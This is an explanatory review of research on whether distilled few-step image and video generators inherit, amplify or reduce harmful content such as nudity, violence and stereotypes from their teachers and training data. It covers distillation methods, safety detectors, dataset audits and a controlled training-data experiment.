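# Whether distilling an image or video generator passes on or amplifies harmful content from its training data

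## How image and video generators are distilled, and how harm is measured

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers of image and video generators use it mainly for speed. A diffusion model, the usual kind of generator, makes a picture by running a large neural network dozens of times in succession. A distilled student makes a comparable picture in about one to eight runs. The teacher learned from images and captions collected from the web, which include pornography, violence and stereotyped depictions of people. The student could produce this material more often than the teacher, less often or equally often, and the definition of distillation doesn't determine which.

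The answer matters because the student is often the model people use. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) notes that few-step models such as SD3.5 Turbo, Sana Sprint and FLUX Schnell routinely reach users as "drop-in replacements" for slower models, while researchers designed most safety benchmarks and most methods for removing unwanted content for the slower ones. A safety test of the teacher covers the student only if the two behave alike. Commercial pressure to use students is strong. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that large video models take minutes per clip on data-centre hardware, and that image generation is among the most power-hungry uses of trained models.

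### Diffusion, flow matching and guidance

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In the version called flow matching or rectified flow, which the FLUX models of Black Forest Labs and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use, training starts from an image x₀ and a sample of random noise z and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · z

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption, and predicts the velocity z − x₀, which is the direction and distance from the image to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Older diffusion models work on the same principle but use other mixing proportions and usually predict the noise itself. In most current systems x₀ is a compressed code for the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

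Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler begins with noise at t = 1, evaluates the network, moves a short way against the predicted velocity, and repeats:

x_next = x_t − (t − t_next) · v(x_t, c, t)

Here v is the network's prediction and c is the text prompt, which a separate text encoder has turned into numbers. Each repetition is one step. A straight path from noise to image would need only one step, but the predictions trace a curved path. This is because a very noisy mixture is compatible with many different images, and a network that minimises squared error predicts something close to their average. As the noise decreases, the prediction becomes more specific and the path bends, so long steps miss it. The original denoising diffusion model used 1,000 steps, and better solvers reduced this to tens. Ziv and Sharif ran their full-step models at the recommended settings of 28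 steps for SD3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX Dev.

Most generators also need help to follow the prompt closely. Classifier-free guidance supplies it by evaluating the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅:

v_guided = v(x_t, ∅, t) + ω · [v(x_t, c, t) − v(x_t, ∅, t)]

The first term is the model's prediction without a prompt. The bracket is the change the prompt makes to that prediction, and the guidance scale ω multiplies this change. At ω = 0 the prompt has no effect, at ω = 1 the formula returns the prompted prediction, and above 1 it extrapolates past that prediction. The recommended value for SD3.5 Large is 3.5. (Some papers start from the prompted prediction and add a multiple of the bracket, so their scale is lower by one.) Guidance strengthens a request for nudity in the same way as any other request. It also doubles the computation, because each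 step needs two evaluations of the model. The video model Wan2.1 needs 100 evaluations over 50 steps, while a distilled student needs four in total.

### Four things called distillation

The word covers four procedures that often occur together and are easy to confuse.

Few-step distillation trains a student to take much longer steps than its teacher. An early method, progressive distillation, trains the student to do in one step what the teacher does in two, then makes that student the new teacher and repeats the process, halving the number of steps each round.

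Guidance distillation removes the double evaluation. FLUX Dev, for example, takes the guidance scale as an extra input and returns the guided prediction in one pass. Black Forest Labs distilled it this way from the unreleased FLUX Pro, but it runs for 50 steps by default, so it is still a full-step model. Many few-step students also have one guidance regime built into their weights. Their training targets come from a guided teacher, and users sample them without separate guidance. Ziv and Sharif call this "baking in", and SD3.5 Turbo is an example.

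Mao and colleagues class ways of making a network smaller, such as pruning and compact architectures, separately from distillation, and many few-step students have exactly as many parameters as their teachers. But the sizes can differ. In *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Boesel and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the student, the teacher and the model that generated the training images one at a time, and found that the student's size affected quality most.

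Finally, a model can learn from pictures that another model made, without imitating that model's internal predictions. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained generators from scratch on about eight million images, all from FLUX and Midjourney, though these generators are not few-step students. The images can also come from a model other than the teacher. For the few-step model *SD3.5-Flash* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter SD3.5 Large generated the training images, while the 2.5-billion-parameter SD3.5 Medium served as teacher. A harmful trait in such a student could have come from either model.

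### How few-step students learn

Almost all the methods below start by copying a pretrained model's weights into the student. They differ in whether they then train the student on real images, images generated by the teacher, or only the teacher's predictions.

In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) train a student model on both real images and a teacher model's predictions. They add noise to a real image and have the student reconstruct a clean one in a single step. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the student's output from real images, and the student's loss falls as the discriminator mistakes its output for real images. They also add noise to the student's output and pass it to the frozen teacher, whose cleaned-up version becomes another target for the student. The total loss is the adversarial term plus 2.5 times the term that measures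 the student's distance from the teacher.

The paper's ablations compared students by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a reference set, with lower scores being closer. Training with both the adversarial and teacher loss terms gave an FID of 20.6, and the adversarial term alone gave 20.8. With the teacher term alone, the student collapsed, scoring 315.6. A student that started from random weights also collapsed, scoring 293.6. The paper concludes that the student adopts its teacher's traits, and prompt-matching did improve when the larger SDXL replaced Stable Diffusion 2.1 as teacher. But changing the teacher moved FID by less than one point, while changing the network from which the student started moved it by seven to nine. By this measure, the copied weights affected the student more than the teacher's corrections did.

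Latent adversarial diffusion distillation, the 2024 successor, replaces real training images with ones the teacher generates at a fixed guidance scale, using prompts from Stable Diffusion 3's original training set. The discriminator works on the teacher's internal features. Sauer, Boesel and colleagues chose generated images because they match their captions better than real ones do. On a standard text-match score, Stable Diffusion 3's images reached 0.35, while real photographs with the same captions averaged 0.29. They left out an extra loss tying the student to the teacher's predictions because it helped with real images but made no difference with generated ones. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX Schnell by this method but has not disclosed the teacher.

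An adversarial loss rewards plausible images but does not by itself guarantee variety. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) points out that this loss does not force the student to follow the teacher's path from noise to image, so the student need not cover every kind of image the teacher makes.

Consistency distillation keeps to that path. It takes a noisy point x_a, usually a training image with noise added, and lets the teacher make one small step to a slightly cleaner point x̂_b. The student, written f, estimates the final clean image from each point, and the loss is the average disagreement:

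L = average of ‖ f(x_a, a) − f(x̂_b, b) ‖²

At the clean end of the path, f must return its input, which gives the chain of comparisons a fixed endpoint. The student learns to match its own estimates at neighbouring points, and the teacher supplies only the short steps between them. Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, stress that distillation is a new phase of training with its own objective, data and dynamics. It can change what the teacher learned as well as pass it on.

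Shortcut consistency applies a related idea to velocities. In *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the target for one long step is the average of the velocities over two consecutive shorter steps, weighted by their lengths. The frozen teacher supplies the velocities for 40 percent of each batch, and a running average of the student's own weights supplies the rest. Real images are used only as starting points, with noise added, and the student is not trained to reproduce them. Cai and colleagues drew them from LAION-POP, a set of 600,000 web images, and obtained comparable results with ten images. Training a three-step student of FLUX Dev took less than a day on one graphics processor. The method needs little enough computing that Ziv and Sharif could make their own FLUX student, FLUX SCFM, whose teacher is known.

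In distribution matching distillation the student trains on its own output. It generates a picture, the training program adds noise, and two networks each estimate a score, meaning the direction in which the noisy picture would become more probable. The frozen teacher gives the score under its own distribution. A critic, which trains continually on the student's latest pictures, gives the score under the student's. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PDMD*, write the resulting signal as

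d = s_critic − s_teacher

and training moves the student's pictures against d, away from what the student already overproduces and towards what the teacher favours. The signal is only as good as the critic. In a toy problem with two clusters of data, Wang and colleagues slowed the critic to a twentieth of the student's learning rate, and the student lost one cluster entirely in 14 of 20 runs.

Later variants train the student on real images again. DMD2 adds a discriminator that compares the student's output with real images. In *DMAD*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with two discriminators, one for teacher samples and one for real data, then removed each in turn. Without real data, the FID of a four-step SDXL student rose from 14.47 to 21.37. Without teacher samples, a video student's total score on the VBench quality benchmark fell from 84.70 to 82.20, with the largest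 loss in how well the video matched the prompt. With both, the students scored better than their multi-step teachers, so distillation does not always reduce quality. A student that trains on real images can also learn things that were absent from its teacher's samples.

| Method | Real images | Teacher's images | Teacher's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Starting points, and the discriminator's standard | None | Yes |
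| Latent adversarial | None | All training images | No, but its features feed the discriminator |
| Consistency | Usually starting points only | None | One short step at a time |
| Shortcut consistency | Starting points only | None | For part of each batch |
| Distribution matching | None in the basic loop; DMD2 adds them | None in the basic loop | On the student's own output |

### Inheritance, amplification and attenuation

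To compare a student with its teacher, an experimenter gives both the same prompts and runs the same automated detector over the results. Friedrich and colleagues define the unsafe rate q as the probability that a detector G flags an image y, when the prompt comes from a set π and the model makes y from that prompt. Write q_T for the teacher's rate and q_S for the student's. There are three possible outcomes:

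- Inheritance: q_S ≈ q_T. The student produces harmful content at about the teacher's rate.
- Amplification: q_S > q_T.
- Attenuation: q_S < q_T.

A claim that two models have approximately equal unsafe rates needs a stated margin. Friedrich and colleagues put the standard error of an unsafe rate at about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 images, so even at that scale a half-point gap between two models could be chance. The apparent size of an effect also depends on whether it is stated in percentage points or as a ratio. A rise from 2 to 4 percent and a rise from 50 to 52 percent are both two points, but only the first doubles how often a user sees unsafe images.

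The measured rate of harmful output depends on the prompts as well as the model. Ziv and Sharif took 1,000 random prompts from NSFW-56k, a collection of sexual prompts, because they found the more popular I2P set insufficiently explicit. On such prompts, they found amplified nudity in both teacher–student pairs they compared. Neither pair included FLUX Schnell, whose teacher is unknown. A difference between it and FLUX Dev could therefore come from a different teacher as easily as from distillation.

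### Why the training data is a different yardstick

"Amplification" can also refer to a comparison between a model's output and its training data. Friedrich and colleagues report a "17-fold amplification" of this kind, based on a detector that flagged 1.2 percent of the training images and 20.6 percent of the generated ones. This figure does not compare a student model with its teacher. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because nine-tenths of the test prompts were adversarial. On the ordinary prompts, the same model's unsafe rate was about 1 percent.

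Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, worked out how far this kind of mismatch can mislead. They compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. For each occupation they measured how much further from an even split the generated images lay:

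A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. The average was 12.57 points, but much of this apparent strong amplification of stereotypes seems to come from differences between the training captions and the test prompts. Captions often state a person's gender, particularly when it is the less expected one ("female mechanic"), whereas the prompts did not. When the researchers left out captions that mentioned gender, the figure fell to 8.66. When they also kept only the captions closest in wording to the prompts, it fell to 4.35. For example, women were 25 percent of the engineers in all the training images, 10 percent in those whose captions gave no gender, and 10 percent in the generated images.

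A teacher–student comparison avoids this problem because both models are given the same prompts. It isolates the effect of distillation but doesn't show where the teacher's tendencies came from. The two measures can also give different results. A student that produces harmful content at the same rate as its teacher may still exceed the rate in the training data by a wide margin, and one that produces it less often than its teacher may still be far from safe.

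### Detectors and what they flag

NudeNet is a neural network that detects body parts in images. It draws a box around each one and assigns it a confidence value. Ziv and Sharif count an image as unsafe if the value reaches 0.2 for any of five classes: exposed buttocks, anus, female breast, female genitalia or male genitalia.

The Stable Diffusion safety checker, which came with early releases of that model, assesses the whole image. It converts the image into a vector with CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, and measures the vector's similarity to a fixed list of unsafe concepts. It flags the image if the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. The concepts are sexual, so the checker does not flag violence or gore. It also makes mistakes in detecting sexual content. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022)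 describes explicit images that it missed and harmless images for the term "system clock" that it blocked.

Q16 covers a broader range of content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting introduced it in 2022 to help people document image datasets, and named it after a question in a standard dataset questionnaire about content that might be offensive, insulting or threatening. It also uses CLIP, tuned on images that people had rated for their moral content, and labels each image only as inappropriate or not. Violence can trigger the inappropriate label, but users can't tell from the label whether violence or something else triggered it.

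LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Its developers trained it on images labelled by experts. For each image, it gives a safety rating, a category and a written rationale, based on a policy that the user can change. Its nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters.

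The share of images flagged as harmful depends heavily on the detector. NudeNet flagged 24 percent of a set of images from SD3.5 Large, while the safety checker flagged 54 percent of the same images. Friedrich and colleagues ran four detectors on the output of a single model and got rates from 9.2 to 19.3 percent. However, all four flagged the smallest share of images from the model whose training data had no flagged images, and larger shares from models trained on more flagged images. Such agreement supports a claim that one model is less safe than another, but not any particular figure for how unsafe either one is.

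Ziv and Sharif also measure repeated attempts with Unsafe@5, the share of prompts for which the detector flags at least one of five images made from different random noise. They added it because a user who wants explicit material can try again, and because few-step students may produce less varied images, which an average over single images would not reveal. For SD3.5 Large, with NudeNet as the detector, the unsafe rate was 24 percent and Unsafe@5 was 52 percent. If every prompt had the same 24 percent risk on each attempt, Unsafe@5 would have been about 75 percent. The flagged images therefore cluster on certain prompts, and the two measures may not rise or fall together when a model changes.

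### What a detector cannot establish

Ziv and Sharif cite evidence that NudeNet and the safety checker agree with human annotators. They consider human judgement the better standard, but did not use it because people would have had to view large amounts of explicit material. Relying on detectors may introduce an error specific to distillation. Students' images can differ from their teachers' in colour and texture, and Wang and colleagues show that images from distribution-matching students can drift into oversaturation. If such changes affect how readily a detector flags an image, part of the measured gap between teacher and student would reflect how the images look rather than what they depict. Using detectors that work in different ways reduces this risk but does not remove it.

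Detectors cannot find some harms because no single image contains them. A picture of a male engineer is unobjectionable, for example, because the stereotype appears only in the proportions across many pictures. Detecting memorisation, the close reproduction of a particular training image, requires searching the training set. All four detectors also take still images, so a test of a video model has to apply them frame by frame and may miss harm in the motion or sound.

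A flag also does not establish that an image is illegal. Friedrich and colleagues use "unsafe" to mean whatever their four detectors flag under their categories and thresholds. They distinguish this from legal categories such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Whether an image is illegal under those laws can depend on the age, identity or consent of the person depicted, which NudeNet's body-part boxes do not record. The researchers could not lawfully train or test on such material, and they warn against treating their rates as evidence that any model produces it. Determining whether a model does would require legally authorised tests and review by qualified experts.

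## How unsafe training images affect the teacher

A student can inherit only what is already in its teacher, and part of that comes from the teacher's training images. Auditors have examined the contents of public datasets, but counting unsafe images does not show how they affect a model, because a rare kind of image may influence its output a great deal or hardly at all. To measure that effect, Friedrich and colleagues trained several generators on data with different amounts of unsafe material and compared their outputs.

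### What audits have found

Much of what outsiders know about the training data of image generators comes from LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to web images with their captions. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. An early audit of a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, found pornography and harmful stereotypes. For *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) then ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from a two-billion-image English dataset in the same family. The classifier flagged less than one percent of the captions in either dataset as hateful, but the share was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger one. Discarding images that an image filter rated as explicit did not remove all the hateful captions.

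In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with databases of known abuse images, and by using classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates. The search found many hundreds of known images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the images came from sources including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

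LAION (2024), the non-profit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. It had checked the dataset against 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported. Many of the other links were probably dead, so LAION treats the figure as an upper limit on known material. Abuse images that nobody had catalogued would not have matched. One of the two cleaned editions also leaves out most sexually explicit images, which removed 176 million links, or 3 percent of the dataset. By these counts, explicit images were tens of thousands of times more common than known abuse images.

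The cleaning does not change models that developers had already trained. LAION-5B is also not an exact record of what those models learned from. Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

Abuse material also turns up in newer collections. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected files in 2025 from data it had gathered for AI training, and removed them before training. The company deliberately used a loose matching threshold and said a high percentage were false positives. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn points out that news coverage mistook these reports for evidence of a large volume of AI-generated images, though none of them concerned a model's output.

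The datasets behind safety tools have the same problem. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful images of minors among the 700,000 images in the NudeNet dataset. Ziv and Sharif compared students with teachers using a nudity detector built from that dataset.

### A controlled experiment

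Friedrich and colleagues surveyed 17 released models, but the survey cannot isolate the effect of training data because the models also differ in size, design and safeguards. To isolate that effect, they trained a single design many times and changed only the data. They used PRX, a flow-matching model with 1.2 billion parameters, and kept its text encoder, T5-Gemma, fixed throughout. Each main run lasted 100,000 training steps, with 256 images per step.

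The starting corpus held 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard, which several of the same researchers had developed, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2 percent) as unsafe. The researchers removed these images to make a clean corpus, and added duplicates of them to make two corpora with 5 and 9.6 percent flagged images. They also used three smaller corpora, for a total of seven.

Each model then made one image for each of 10,000 prompts. A thousand prompts were harmless, and the rest were adversarial, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories of harm. Many of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share models and prompts, so they partly reflect real use. The researchers also ran Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma 2 and the Stable Diffusion safety checker, but the rates below come from LlavaGuard unless another detector is named.

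Friedrich, the lead author, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators and supplied some of the study's computing power. The company has a commercial interest in how people explain unsafe output. The team has released its models, images and safety labels to researchers who apply for access, so others can check the results.

| Training images | Flagged share | Flagged images | Unsafe rate, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
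|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

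Among the four large corpora, the unsafe rate rose with the flagged share, but by less and less. The first 1.2 percentage points of flagged images added 4.1 points of unsafe output, while going from 5 to 9.6 percent added only 0.9. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a saturating curve to the results, with p as the flagged share in percent:

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The fraction equals one half at p = 1.2 and approaches one as p grows, so the curve levels off near 27 percent. If the curve is right, the original corpus already had half of the maximum effect, and a developer gains more by removing the last percent of unsafe images than by cutting their share from ten percent to five. But the curve has four adjustable numbers and the seven corpora had only four different flagged shares, so a close fit is weak evidence for this exact shape. The paper also presents the last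 corpus in the table as a successful prediction of the curve, but that corpus had the same flagged share as one the researchers had already measured.

Chance differences between training runs do not explain the main effect. Five models trained on the original corpus had average unsafe rates between 21.6 and 22.0 percent, while five trained on the clean corpus had average rates between 14.5 and 19.3 percent. The 16.6 percent figure for clean data is therefore much less precise than its sampling error of 0.4 points implies. The published grid of these results may also contain an error, because for both corpora the first row has the same five values as the first column, which would almost never happen with independent measurements. A separate set of runs with a new random seed reproduced the rates at 0, 1.2 and 9.6 percent to within 0.4 points.

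Filtering cost nothing measurable in image quality. The clean corpus gave an FID of 28.1 and the original 27.9.

### Proportion or number of unsafe images

A larger dataset with the same flagged share contains more unsafe images, so the researchers tested the effects of share and number separately. They first put the same 96,000 flagged images into a corpus of 7.94 million images and into one of a million. The unsafe rate was 20.6 percent with the larger corpus and 26.2 percent with the smaller one. They then held the flagged share at 1.2 percent and cut the corpus from 7.94 million to one million images, which removed seven-eighths of the flagged images. The rate went from 20.6 to 21.5 percent, a difference that chance could explain. At 100,000 images it rose to 23.5 percent, which they attribute to the low variety of such a small corpus.

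In these comparisons, a higher proportion of unsafe images also meant more training on them, because every run processed 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats. Each image came up about three times in the large corpus and about 26 times in the million-image corpus. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a model for twice the usual time on a corpus with 0.6 percent flagged images. Doubling its exposure to flagged images this way raised its unsafe rate only from 18.4 percent after 100,000 steps to 18.8 percent after 200,000. Doubling the proportion to 1.2 percent instead raised the rate by 1.6 percentage points. This supports proportion as the cause, but it rests on a single run.

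### Which prompts and which harms

The whole effect came from adversarial prompts. On harmless prompts, the share of images flagged as unsafe stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 percent and followed no pattern. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that ordinary users would not notice the contamination. However, the test used only a thousand harmless prompts, which produced 5 to 15 flagged images for each rate, so it could have missed a change of half a percentage point. It also could not have detected stereotypes.

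The effect of unsafe training images varied widely by category. In the original corpus, images of weapons and drugs made up 37.5 percent of the flagged images but added only 0.8 percentage points to the unsafe rate. Nudity made up 27.9 percent and added 1.8 points, nearly half of the total increase. Between the clean corpus and the one with 9.6 percent flagged images, the share of generated images flagged for nudity rose from 2.7 to 5.1 percent, and for violence from 5.0 to 7.1 percent. Hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with the flagged share. The researchers suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity or a wound looks like, while whether a scene is humiliating depends more on context. Filtering a teacher's training data should therefore reduce nudity more reliably than hateful imagery.

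### The floor that remains after filtering

A model trained on the clean corpus still had an unsafe rate of 16.6 percent. LlavaGuard could have missed unsafe images in that corpus, so the researchers built a stricter one, keeping only images that all four detectors rated safe. This removed another 14.7 percent of the images, mostly because LlamaGuard 3 flagged them. Training on the stricter corpus lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.6 percent.

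They also tested whether the floor came from using generated images. They took 1.5 million real photographs from *MONET* (2026), a public dataset that draws its LAION images only from the cleaned release and applies further filters for explicit content. After they removed everything LlavaGuard flagged, training on these photographs gave an unsafe rate of 23.1 percent, compared with 16.6 percent for generated images. The smaller size of the corpus probably does not explain the higher rate, since training on 769,000 generated images gave 15.3 percent. The photographs also differ from the generated images in subject, captions and realism, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

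Friedrich and colleagues think the model builds unsafe pictures out of safe parts. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid may be able to combine them on request. They made 16 images for each of 256 prompts with the clean model. LlavaGuard flagged none of the 16 images for 57 percent of the prompts, some for 40 percent, and all for 2 percent. Unsafe output therefore depended mostly on chance in each attempt, not on a fixed set of prompts that always failed.

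Detector error may also account for some of the floor. The clean model's unsafe rate was 33.5 percent after 25,000 training steps and fell to 15.6 percent by the end of training. At 12,500 steps, all the models produced only noise, so the images at 25,000 steps were probably still malformed. It seems more likely that LlavaGuard misread distorted bodies as nudity or injury than that the model depicted more real harm at that stage.

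The text encoder affected the floor more than stricter filtering did. The researchers retrained the model with two different encoders, CLIP and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers trained to unlearn unsafe concepts.

| Text encoder | Clean corpus | Original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The paper credits SafeCLIP with a 42 percent reduction in the unsafe rate relative to T5-Gemma. The reduction is 35 percent relative to ordinary CLIP, a comparison that isolates the effect of the safety training. Flagged training images raised the unsafe rate by 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, whichever encoder the model used. The researchers also tried subtracting an "unsafe direction", the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts, from T5-Gemma's output. This did not lower the unsafe rate, which was 15.6 percent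 before and 16.8 percent after. So either the encoder represents unsafe requests in a more complicated way, or the image network supplies much of the harmful content itself.

Tripling the size of the image network made little difference to the unsafe rate. The larger model, with 3.6 billion parameters, had an unsafe rate of 16.3 percent when trained on the clean corpus and 19.7 percent when trained on the original. The smaller model's rates were 16.6 and 20.6 percent.

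### The claim of 17-fold amplification

Friedrich and colleagues calculate a 17-fold amplification by dividing the share of generated images that are unsafe by the share of training images flagged as unsafe. Much of that amplification reflects their mostly adversarial prompts. On harmless prompts alone, the two shares are 0.9 percent and 1.2 percent, which would be a reduction. That comparison isn't fair either, because harmless prompts leave out the captions that went with unsafe training images.

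The ratio also fails for the clean model, which had an unsafe rate of 16.6 percent with no flagged images, so its ratio would be infinite. Only the 4.1 points by which the original model's rate exceeded the clean model's are attributable to the flagged images.

The size of the ratio also depends on the detector. The other three detectors rated both the training images and the output of the model trained on them:

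| Detector | Training images flagged | Generated images flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 20.6% | 17 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7% | 22.9% | 13 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.4% | 12.0% | 5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 12.8% | 11.0% | 0.9 |

By LlamaGuard 3's standard, the model produced unsafe images slightly less often than they occurred in its training data, even on mostly adversarial prompts.

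Seshadri and colleagues had found the same kind of error in their study of gender and occupations. They call it a paradox that a model trained to reproduce its data seems to exaggerate the data's biases, and they attribute this to a mismatch between captions and prompts. For instance, captions stated the person's gender for 68 percent of the training images of female mechanics, against 30 percent for male mechanics, so the prompt "a mechanic" resembles the captions of men more than those of women. A word can also have different meanings in captions and prompts. Training captions with "president" often referred to the head of a company or a sports body, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders.

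Their most direct test removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts. Average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 0.68. Much of this agreement between the training and generated images was automatic, because a caption that names a gender specifies what the model should draw. With captions that did not mention gender, average amplification was still only 2.05 points. A comparable test for unsafe content would prompt the model with a random sample of its own training captions and compare the unsafe rate of its outputs with the flagged share of the paired training images. The 17-fold figure comes from a different comparison, so it cannot show whether the model amplifies what it learned.

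### Generated training images and later fine-tuning

Two results from the experiment bear on distillation, though neither is a test of few-step distillation.

The original corpus consisted of images from FLUX and Midjourney, and the 1.2 percent that LlavaGuard flagged raised the new model's unsafe rate by 4.1 points. Harmful content can therefore pass from one generator to another through images, even if the second model doesn't copy the first one's weights or predictions. Latent adversarial distillation could pass on harmful content this way because it trains the student entirely on images from a generator. But the 1.2 percent depends on what the dataset creators asked FLUX and Midjourney to draw. It was not measured on the same 10,000 prompts, so the experiment cannot establish whether the new models showed inheritance, amplification or attenuation.

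The other result concerns training that starts from an existing model, as few-step distillation usually does. The researchers fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 attractive images that all four detectors rated entirely safe. Every model became less safe. For the model first trained on the cleanest data, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, the largest increase among models trained on the large corpora. For the model whose original training data had 9.6 percent flagged images, it rose from 26.4 to 32.2 percent. The advantage of clean data therefore shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. SafeCLIP gave no protection against the increase, although the model that used it remained safer than the one with T5-Gemma.

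Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic, so they could carry out harmful requests more convincingly. Image defects are another possible cause. When the researchers repeated the procedure with SafeCLIP, the full 20,000 steps damaged the images so badly that LlavaGuard flagged them because of the defects. After cutting the fine-tuning to 1,000 steps, they still found increases of 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 with SafeCLIP, so severe damage probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

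A developer who distils a model on safe images therefore can't assume the student will be at least as safe as its teacher. But the fine-tuning result doesn't mean the student will be less safe. Fine-tuning taught these models to match a small set of attractive pictures, while most distillation methods also use the teacher's predictions or internal features to guide the student. If the teacher already makes polished images, the student may also have little room for the gain in realism that Friedrich and colleagues suspect.

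## What the theory of distillation predicts

If a student imitates its teacher perfectly, it makes each possible image with the same probability as the teacher for every prompt. The two models then have the same unsafe rate, because the rate for a prompt is the total probability of the images that the detector flags. This is true whatever the training loss. Methods that compare whole distributions minimise a divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions are identical, so a student that reaches zero matches its teacher whichever divergence was used.

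A student can match its teacher's distribution of images perfectly and still turn the same sample of noise into a different picture. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (Li, Jones and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss in distribution matching distillation (DMD) depends only on the overall distribution of the student's images. In the paper's experiments, a student for a two-dimensional chessboard pattern matched the pattern but paired noise with points very differently from its teacher. A student for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, mostly kept its teacher's pairings, although the loss did not require it. Therefore, if a student makes an explicit image from noise that its teacher turned into a harmless one, that single case is not evidence of amplification.

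In practice the divergence never reaches zero, and its size does not show whether the student produces more or less harmful content than its teacher. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If half of the teacher's images for some prompt are explicit, the minimum KL divergence is about 0.02 whether the student's share is 60 percent or 40 percent. A low training loss is therefore compatible with either amplification or attenuation, so any prediction has to start from how the student departs from its teacher.

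### Guidance

Baked-in guidance could affect a student's unsafe rate, because guidance changes how often explicit images appear. At each noise level, a diffusion model's prediction is equivalent to a score, the gradient of the log probability density. Putting scores into the guidance formula gives

∇ log p(x) + ω · [∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)]

where p(x) is the density without a prompt and p(x | c) is the density with prompt c. This expression is itself the score of another density:

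p_ω(x | c) ∝ p(x) · (p(x | c) / p(x))^ω

*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes the guided distribution as a tilted version of the prompted distribution. Guidance takes the factor by which the prompt makes an image more or less likely and raises it to the power ω.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's images are explicit without a prompt and 30 percent are explicit with a certain prompt. Assume that the prompt multiplies the probability of every explicit image by one factor and of every other image by another. At ω = 2, explicit images have a weight of 0.1 × (0.3/0.1)² = 0.9, and the others have a weight of 0.9 × (0.7/0.9)² ≈ 0.54. The explicit share is then 0.9/1.44, or about 62 percent. If the prompt instead lowers the explicit share to 5 percent, the same calculation gives about 2.4 percent.

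| Guidance scale ω | Prompt that raises the explicit share to 30% | Prompt that lowers it to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 62% | 2.4% |
| 3.5 | 93% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.3% |

Guidance therefore increases explicit output on prompts that already make it more likely than no prompt would, and reduces it on the rest.

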